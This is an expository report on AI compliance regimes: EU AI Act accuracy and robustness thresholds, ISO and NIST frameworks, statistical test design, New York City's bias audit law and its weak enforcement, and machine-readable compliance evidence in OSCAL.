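For the paper, the authors also wrote a set of management records for Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) were conforming. Only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) also reached the highest category for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system. Under other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company is fictional, these figures don't measure how common such gaps are in practice.

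Meridian had left the network that carries stop commands to its robots outside the scope of its management system, and had listed controls as implemented without evidence that anyone operated them. The 89.9% figure also does not show the seven major nonconformities, any one of which would normally delay certification.

### A framework without certificates

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers many of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001, but organisations cannot be certified against it. It is voluntary guidance with four functions: establishing policies and responsibilities (govern), working out the context and risks of a system (map), assessing those risks (measure) and acting on them (manage). A July 2024 supplement on generative AI proposes more than 200 actions across 12 areas of risk.

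The framework describes outcomes and lets organisations choose how to reach them and how much risk to tolerate. It has no formal pass mark or certification body, so a customer who wants to check a company's claim to follow it has to examine the company's work. When a company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an outsider has already examined a sample of that work.

A framework can gain legal weight without certification. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI law recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. If the law had taken effect in that form, courts might have had to decide what counts as following the NIST framework.

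### The case for process standards

Process standards have advantages that product tests lack, so they are more than unfinished tests. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomes EN 18286 for translating legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. ANEC contributed to the standard, so it is partly praising its own work.

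One advantage is that the same text applies to a hiring system, a credit score and a fall detector, while a useful accuracy test has to be written for each. A regulator that waited for all those tests would leave most systems without any standard for years.

Process standards also accommodate change better than product certification does. Agencies that use a certified cryptographic module may have to choose between the certified version and the patched one. Under the draft of EN 18286, the provider reviews each change, planned or unintended, and the quality management system stays in place. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the provider can describe future changes in advance, along with the data, test methods and limits it will use to decide whether to accept them. A machine could then run those tests on every update, which would combine the flexibility of a process standard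 with the repeatability of a product test.

A third argument is that laboratories do not test for faults nobody has thought of. None tested for the weakness in Infineon's key generation before researchers discovered it in 2017. Once such a flaw is known, the company needs to find out quickly which versions and customers are affected, tell those customers, and correct the cause. The draft requires procedures for all of this, and a test before sale cannot replace them.

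Finally, a process standard assigns responsibility. The draft requires the provider to make a specific role accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that control risks. The provider remains responsible for any of this work that it outsources.

These advantages are greatest where the risks are unforeseen or the product keeps changing, and smaller for a known, measurable property, such as how often a hiring system overlooks qualified applicants. If a company's 70% limit proves too low, its records may show who approved it and why, but EN 18286 contained no figure for that person to use.

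## Accuracy and robustness under the EU AI Act: requirements without thresholds

A provider that follows EN 18286 must set limits for its own tests, because Article 15 of the AI Act gives no figures. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Accuracy is how well a system performs its task, robustness is how well it continues to do so when conditions get worse, and cybersecurity is how well it withstands deliberate interference.

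### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

On robustness, the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Taken literally, this is stricter than "appropriate", because a provider could break the rule by supplying a good system that it could easily have improved. Nobody can test this requirement directly, since a tester would have to compare the system with every version the provider could have built.

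The Act lists cybersecurity problems that a provider must address where appropriate. An attacker may tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with a ready-made component (model poisoning), craft an input that causes a mistake (an adversarial example), or extract confidential information. The list also includes flaws in the model.

Machine-learning researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a question of robustness, while the Act places them under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the two vocabularies and interprets both the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as demands for resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider may find tests for the same weakness in both a robustness standard and a cybersecurity standard.

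The Act requires thresholds but leaves the provider to set them. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The word "prior" matters because a provider that sees the results first can always choose a threshold that its system meets. An assessor can check that the thresholds came first by comparing the date of the test plan with the date of the results. A signed timestamp from an outside service would make that check hard to cheat, although a provider could still run a private test before writing the plan.

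The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Outsiders can test these declarations. Suppose the instructions for a hiring system state that its shortlist agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of applicants. If an authority collected applications, asked recruiters to judge them and found only 71% agreement, it could show that the declaration was wrong even though the law sets no threshold. But a provider that truthfully declared 60% would pass the same check. Declarations put pressure on such a provider to improve only if customers can compare products, which may be difficult because providers can declare different metrics.

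### What the Commission requested and what the drafts contain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". Its section on accuracy is fairly detailed, but the sections on robustness and cybersecurity mostly refer back to the Act.

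| Subject | Article 15 | Request for standards | Drafts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Appropriate level"; the provider declares levels and metrics | Providers select, declare, measure and validate metrics and levels; where justified, the standards set metrics for certain systems | prEN 18229-4, begun in August |
| Robustness | "Appropriate level"; "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Cover all of Article 15(4) | prEN 18229-5, begun in August; ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, for neural networks |
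| Cybersecurity | "Appropriate level"; resilience against unauthorised third parties | Cover all of Article 15(5) and take account of EU security rules for digital products | prEN 18282, at enquiry since May |

The request defines accuracy as the capability to perform the task the system was designed for, and distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is usually the share of correct answers. For example, if one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99% of the time but useless for its task. The request comes closest to asking for thresholds where it mentions measuring accuracy "against suitably defined levels" for certain systems, but the words "where justified" let the drafters decide whether to set any.

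Sources differ on which draft covers accuracy and robustness because the parts of prEN 18229 have changed numbers. In May 2025, CEN planned Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness". AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, still described that part as the future basis for assessing both. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. One entry for Part 2 in a German register combines the old title with a summary of the new contents. CEN began separate projects on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) on 4 August 2026.

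The renumbering has practical consequences. Work on Parts 4 and 5 started three months after the logging part went to enquiry, and the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it. CEN describes the scope of Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector", so the same text will have to cover both hiring software and medical devices.

Cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". It has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem in Article 15(5). Another clause covers testing, including red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial examples and attempts to extract information. That clause also deals with what testers should assume the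 attacker knows. A system that withstands an outsider, who can only submit images and see the answers, may still fail against someone with a copy of the model, who can calculate which changes to an image will mislead it.

The draft's subclause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which is hardly enough for numerical limits on every attack and every kind of high-risk system, so providers will probably have to set most of them. The definition of an adversarial example is also loose, requiring a "small" change to an input that causes "significantly different" behaviour. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another and justify the alternative in their documentation. This is sensible while defences are immature, but two providers could then run different tests and both conform.

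Criteria can be objective without being numerical. For example, a standard could require a provider to record the origin and hash of every ready-made component, and a program could check that. Such a rule is harder to write for adversarial examples, because the relevant measure is how often the attacks succeed.

The clearest pass rules come from an international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, in which ISO (2025) sets out statistical tests for neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. The draft offers three rules:

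1. The tester measures performance in expected and unexpected conditions. The system passes if the drop is smaller than a threshold.
2. The tester changes inputs in a known way, for example by swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and counts how often the system responds wrongly. It passes if the failure rate is below a threshold.
3. The tester estimates the probability that the system will violate a stated property, often by searching for rare failures. It passes if the probability is below a critical value.

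In each case the organisation has to set the threshold in advance, based on the task, the context and good practice, so the draft gives the form of an acceptance criterion but not its value. ISO describes two further methods as suitable only for comparing models. An organisation that sets no threshold at the outset must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". With this loophole, developers may see how well the system performs before they choose the threshold it has to meet.

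### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single value would be hard to find. Broadly, a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. To test this, somebody has to decide what should stay stable (the robustness "of what") and which input changes, called perturbations, the system should withstand (the robustness "to what").

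A robust system keeps some measure of performance stable. Two common measures are precision, the share of selected items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the system finds. A filter that selects videos for children needs high precision, because showing one violent video is worse than leaving out several harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may prefer high recall and accept some false alarms. If dirt on the shop's camera lens halves both the correct alarms and the false ones, precision stays the same but recall falls by half. The system is then robust to dirt when measured by precision, but not when measured by recall.

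Perturbations may be natural, such as noise, bad weather or a different population, or adversarial, meaning that someone designed them to cause errors. Tamponi and colleagues identify three things that determine which ones are relevant:

- The use case includes the task and the setting. A system that reads hospital scans may meet different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses.
- The data determine what a perturbation looks like. Images become blurred or noisy, while text acquires typing errors, substituted words or changes of style.
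- The model has weaknesses of its own. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

Two published studies used the same general type of neural network to detect disease in images. In the first, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tried six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. They trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States as well. Both studies measured how much AUROC changed, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The tests have little else in common, and a good result on one would not predict a good result on the other. The comparison does not establish that either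 test was right for its hospital, because researchers also choose tests to suit their research questions.

As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that set shared principles and terms, with more specific standards under them that list the relevant perturbations for each field. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, and providers could contribute to it. A maker of X-ray software might then have to test it on images from a second hospital instead of choosing an easier test. But the repository would only be advisory, experts in each field would still need to agree on limits, and providers would have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass.

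AESIA's guide gives a specific example of a test, for a system that detects false complaints. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words at random with words from a general Spanish list, and checks whether the classification stays the same. A computer could run this thousands of times, but the steps include no pass mark. Random replacement can also change the facts. If "knife" becomes "table" in a report of a robbery, a different answer may be correct, and the test would wrongly count it as a failure.

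### One classifier, different verdicts

A real system shows how much depends on these choices. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assesses a program that classifies faces as angry, afraid, calm or surprised for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The program classified 68.19% of test images correctly, above a stated minimum of 60%.

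The team also measured accuracy on altered images and for different groups of people. The table applies three possible pass rules to the team's results. The study used the 60% minimum only for overall accuracy, and the limits on the drop in accuracy are illustrative.

| Images | Accuracy | At least 60% | Drop under 15 points | Drop under 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 68.19% | Pass | – | – |
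| Altered lighting, noise or covered faces | Above 66% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Blurred | 54.89% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.61% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A provider that tested only noise would report a pass under all three rules, and its figures would be correct. On blurred images, the drop is 13.3 points, so a provider using correct figures would report a pass under the 15-point limit and a fail under the other two.

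Autischer and colleagues found the result for blur acceptable because the installation can control how sharp its images are. This is reasonable for a fixed camera and a viewer who stands in front of it, but it would be a weak justification for the same program on a bus, where both the camera and the passengers move.

The test also used the same types of alteration that the team had used to create extra training images. The results therefore show how well the program handles types of alteration it was trained on, and are weaker evidence about others, such as glare from a window.

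### Existing attempts to supply the test

Autischer and colleagues took their questions from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Assessors use it to examine a system on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team covered only fairness and reliability and said they lacked time for the others.

The first version of the program classified 53.88% of images correctly. In further tests, its average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split across the four emotions would give. The team rebuilt the model, added training images and raised confidence to 78.7%, which it counted as an improvement in reliability. But if 78.7% is the average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68.19% of the time. A better criterion would limit the difference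 between average confidence and accuracy.

The fairness result is also open to question. Accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by up to 7.85 points between racial groups, and the team considered both gaps acceptable. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was more than 22 points below the overall figure. The team listed this as a known limitation, explaining that it had found no more training data and that older people were not the installation's main audience. It concluded that the system met the catalogue's fairness criteria, but another assessor could have concluded the opposite from the same numbers.

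The exercise was still useful because testing exposed problems that the earlier documentation had hidden. But the team assessed its own system, and a pass under the catalogue does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

COMPL-AI evaluates large language models, which generate text and underlie many chatbots. The Zurich company LatticeFlow developed it with ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute. The first version, from 2024, derived 12 technical requirements from six principles in the Act and matched them to 27 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* reports that none of the 12 models tested fully met the requirements. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* notes that the scores are relative and that COMPL-AI's developers proposed no thresholds for compliance. This makes the result hard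 to interpret, because the scores can be used to rank models but not to decide whether a model passes.

The models in that comparison are now far out of date, but the software remains in use. The current version of COMPL-AI has 23 benchmarks so far, a public leaderboard and a command that runs the tests on a user's own model. It uses Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating AI models. Two parties can therefore run the same test code, which is a large part of a test method. COMPL-AI's developers want to extend the mapping to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

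INSAIT names copyright and user privacy as legal requirements that are hard to benchmark. A benchmark can check whether a model repeats passages from known books, but not whether a company had the right to train on them.

COMPL-AI also differs from Article 15 in scope. It tests language models, which can serve many purposes, while the article applies to high-risk systems with an intended purpose. A company could build a hiring product on the model at the top of the leaderboard, give it poor instructions and produce bad shortlists, and the model's score would stay the same. COMPL-AI could help the company choose a model, but the company would still have to test the complete product on job applications.

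In 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, which combines tests with a questionnaire. AI Verify breaks 11 principles into criteria that a company can check. For fairness, explainability and robustness, software runs technical tests on the model. The robustness test alters the input data and compares the model's performance before and after. For principles such as accountability and human oversight, the company answers questions about its processes and cites documents as evidence.

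The division shows readers of an AI Verify report which conclusions rest on measurements and which rest on the company's account of its work. The toolkit does not define how large a drop in performance is acceptable, so a completed report presents findings but does not certify the system. The toolkit's designers intended it for companies with different products and values, and a universal pass mark would have suited fewer of them.

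All three efforts made it easier to run tests and record the results, but none provides a threshold that an outside body has justified for a particular use. A regulator could set one, for example by requiring software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis to find a minimum share of confirmed cases in a specified set of images. The regulator would first have to decide how many missed cases to tolerate in return for fewer false alarms.

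### How much a clean test proves

Even with an agreed limit, a test needs enough trials. As with random tests of a cryptographic algorithm, a system that fails on a fraction *p* of cases has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

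(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. 300 trials without a failure support only a claim that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of below 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials, and below 0.01% takes 30,000. If a hiring system handles 100,000 applications a year, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with almost 1,000 failures a year.

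A rule that compares only the measured failure rate with the limit can be far too lenient. Suppose the limit is 1% and a system's true rate is 2%. In 50 trials, the system has a 36% chance of making no mistakes and therefore passing. The second rule in ISO's draft compares the measured rate with the limit and does not prescribe a number of trials. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit.

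The stricter rule can reject systems that are good enough. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To avoid this, the standard could require more trials and allow a few failures. For example, a system with three failures in 1,000 trials would still meet a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 trials without a failure. If the provider can take the test 20 times with new cases and report only the best result, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 63%. An acceptance criterion therefore needs a rule about failed attempts. A testing service that logs every run could enforce that rule, as long as providers cannot practise on the same cases elsewhere.

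### When use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and randomly sampled from the cases the system will encounter. AI tests often violate both assumptions.

Suppose a company tests its hiring system on 300 digital documents and finds no failures. In real use, 5% of applicants send scanned pages, and the system misreads 40% of those. The overall failure rate is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, twice the 1% upper bound calculated from the test. Testing another 3,000 digital documents without a failure would lower the calculated bound to about 0.1%, even further below the actual rate.

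The mix of users can also change while the system stays the same. ISO gives the example of a German speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men. If it correctly recognises 95% of women's sentences and 85% of men's, its accuracy is 90% for the intended mix and 87% for the actual one. The provider can report results for each group so that customers can estimate the accuracy for their own users.

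Test results are not independent when many cases come from a few originals. Suppose a tester makes 30 altered copies of each of 10 complaints. If the copies of each complaint all succeed or fail together, the 300 results contain only as much information as 10 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. A perturbation test report should therefore state the number of original cases as well as the total.

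Adversarial attacks also undermine the calculation, because an attacker searches for an input that works instead of choosing inputs at random. A system may fail on only one image in a million and still be insecure if an attacker can find that image in a few minutes. A better acceptance criterion for security would state how much time, access and skill the testers had and how often they succeeded, although a later attacker may still know a better method.

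Finally, Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, but both the system and its surroundings change. ISO's draft requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during use and apply the same thresholds as before release. Some properties are easy to monitor this way. For example, a program can add typing errors to real applications and check whether the ranking changes, and nobody needs to know the correct ranking. Accuracy is harder to monitor because measuring it requires correct answers. An employer can observe how well the people it hires perform, but it rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A hiring system could therefore reject many good applicants for years without those errors appearing in the employer's data.

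## New York City's bias audit law: a fixed formula and weak compliance

New York City prescribed a formula for measuring bias in hiring software, whereas the EU's AI Act lets providers choose their own metrics for accuracy. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

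### Selection rates and impact ratios

DCWP (2023) set out the calculation in its final rules. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The audit does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 385 of 800 applicants. The example includes only two racial groups to keep it short.

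| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both 0.90, but the ratio for Black women is 0.70. An auditor who looked at sex and race separately would have missed most of that gap.

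Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor does not need to know any employer's cut-off, but this method can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the impact ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.25.

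### The four-fifths rule

The ratio comes from federal practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978 with three other federal agencies. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In the example, the ratio of 0.70 for Black women falls below that threshold. If the system had selected 40 of them instead of 35, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

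The EEOC has called this a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not decide a case. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a selection procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

New York City adopted the ratio without the threshold or the second step. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.30 complies with the city's law if it publishes that figure and meets the other duties. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue.

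The federal side of this arrangement changed in 2026. The EEOC plans to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Justice Department has issued an opinion that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", but former officials dispute this, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. If the department's view prevails, a low ratio will carry less weight in federal cases.

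The city's formula does not depend on the guidelines, but its categories come from the EEO-1 report, a form employers use to report the race and sex of their staff to the EEOC. In a July 2026 Federal Register notice, the EEOC proposed abolishing that report. If it does, the city would probably have to write its own list of categories.

### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

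The figures do not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same hiring system. The first gives its score a weight of 50%, the interview 30% and references 20%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%, so it does not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

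Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an investigator finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers not to publish. Of 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which suggests that the law changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

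The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. Audits may be more or less common among employers that hire warehouse or restaurant staff.

The published results were strikingly good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect, but could not prove, that employers with worse results kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study reported clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and the team knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups. Withholding bad results could be rational, because one continuing violation, at $1,500 a day, costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more.

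### Whose data go into an audit

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less favorable results in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, they gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

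This is more consistent with the earlier figure than it looks, because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one such ratio. Ratios within an audit are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it does show that a single low ratio among 23 is weak evidence of bias, particularly when the group is small. If ten people from a group apply and the highest selection rate of any group is 50%, selecting three of them instead of four lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.60.

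The formula also does not specify which data the auditor uses. The normal source is historical data from use of the tool, but under certain conditions an employer may rely on data pooled from several employers. A company can therefore post an audit that contains little information about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical results in reports from different employers, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

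If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define only as data that is not historical. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour no group, so the ratios should be close to 1 however the tool treats real applicants.

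Auditors may leave certain periods out of an audit as long as the public summary discloses this, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). They may also omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the summary must still give that group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

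Applicants who do not state their race or sex are a bigger problem, and 83% of the audits had some. Suppose that 40 more people, fewer than 5% of all applicants, had applied in the example without giving these details. If all 40 were Black women and the system rejected them, Black women's selection rate would be 35 ÷ 140, or 25%, and their impact ratio would be 0.50. If the system selected all 40, the rate would be 75 ÷ 140, or about 54%, the highest of any group, and the ratio would be 1.

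Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, but when the team assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share was still 28%.

Auditors applied even the fixed formula differently, because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. As a result, 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible when the highest selection rate is the denominator. The choice of comparison group can change the outcome. A group with a selection rate of 42% has a ratio of 0.70 when compared with a group selected at 60%, but 0.84 if the auditor excludes the 60% group and uses the next highest rate, 50%.

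The audits were also weakly tied to specific jobs and tool versions. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and without version numbers it was hard to know whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP keeps no public register of audits, and it has relied mainly on complaints to find employers that lack an audit. Rejected applicants are badly placed to complain, since they may not know that the employer used a tool, let alone how much it affected the decision.

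In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that judged DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These possible violations are unproven, but the gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers had no consistent procedure. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but used neither. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached DCWP.

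In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and method, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. They also report that DCWP had picked the 32 companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers with published audits. The review could therefore find flawed audits, but it could not find employers that had failed to publish one.

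DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. The second reason is weak because, under null compliance, that evidence would be missing whether or not most employers were complying.

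The agency has since become more active. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, November 2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. It is less clear how much has changed for hiring tools. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) still said that enforcement of Local Law 144 would tighten if DCWP carried out the recommendations.

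### The wrong metric or the wrong scope

One explanation for the law's disappointing results is that the city chose the wrong metric. During the rule-making, a commenter told DCWP that fairness "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that an audit must also consider validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they are supposed to. Suppose a tool selects the best half of the men and a random half of the women. The impact ratio is 1, but the tool is unfair to qualified women. Conversely, a fair test of a skill the job requires may produce a low ratio. The federal guidelines therefore follow a low ratio with a check of whether the test is related to the job, a step the city left out. The audits also cover only sex and race, although employers could discriminate by age or disability too.

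The other explanation is that the metric worked and the rest of the law failed. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contained a ratio that could attract a lawyer's attention, so the formula did not clear every tool. Outsiders could also notice impossible ratios and selection rates that did not match the numbers beside them, because every audit had to use the same formula rather than a measure of fairness chosen by the employer. But they could not find audits that employers had not published, and a better metric would not have changed that.

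The second explanation has stronger evidence because it accounts for both the small number of audits and the problems the city overlooked. But enforcement alone would mostly produce more audits that use pooled data and median scores. Those faults come from the rules around the ratio, and DCWP could correct them by requiring each employer to report ratios at its own cut-off, using data from its own applicants where there are enough of them.

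The problems of scope and missing audits also have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, and that each audit carry a version number. A program could then check that every registered tool has an audit less than a year old, but someone would still have to look for unregistered tools.

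Other states have not copied the formula. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which New York City's law does not do. Connecticut's law, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but requires notices instead of audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers will have a reason to test their tools but no prescribed method.

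## Compliance rules and evidence that software can read

New York City prescribed the formula for a bias audit but not a format for the report. If the city had required a structured format, a program could have rejected any report that left out the job or the version of the tool. Cybersecurity has such a format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST develops with industry. Researchers have begun to propose similar formats for AI.

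### From a catalogue of controls to a repair plan

OSCAL describes security controls, and the evidence about them, in files that programs can read. A schema lists the fields a file must contain and the kinds of value each may hold, so a program can check for missing or malformed entries. According to NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language*, users can write OSCAL files in XML, JSON or YAML, three text formats for structured data, and convert between them without losing information.

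*Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) lists seven released models, or document types, in three layers. NIST explains that each layer uses information from the ones below it. The last column of the table applies the models to a hiring system that must keep logs.

| Layer | Model | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Catalogue | A library of controls | "Record every transaction", among many others |
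| Control | Profile | A selection of controls for a particular use | The controls that apply to hiring systems |
| Implementation | Component definition | How one product or part supports the controls | How a logging library detects altered records |
| Implementation | System security plan | How the whole system implements the selected controls | Where the system stores its logs and who can change them |
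| Assessment | Assessment plan | What to test, when, and against which criteria | 200 scripted transactions, with no record missing |
| Assessment | Assessment results | The outcome of each test | 199 records found, so the control is not satisfied |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones | Repairs still outstanding | Find the cause of the missing record by a set date |

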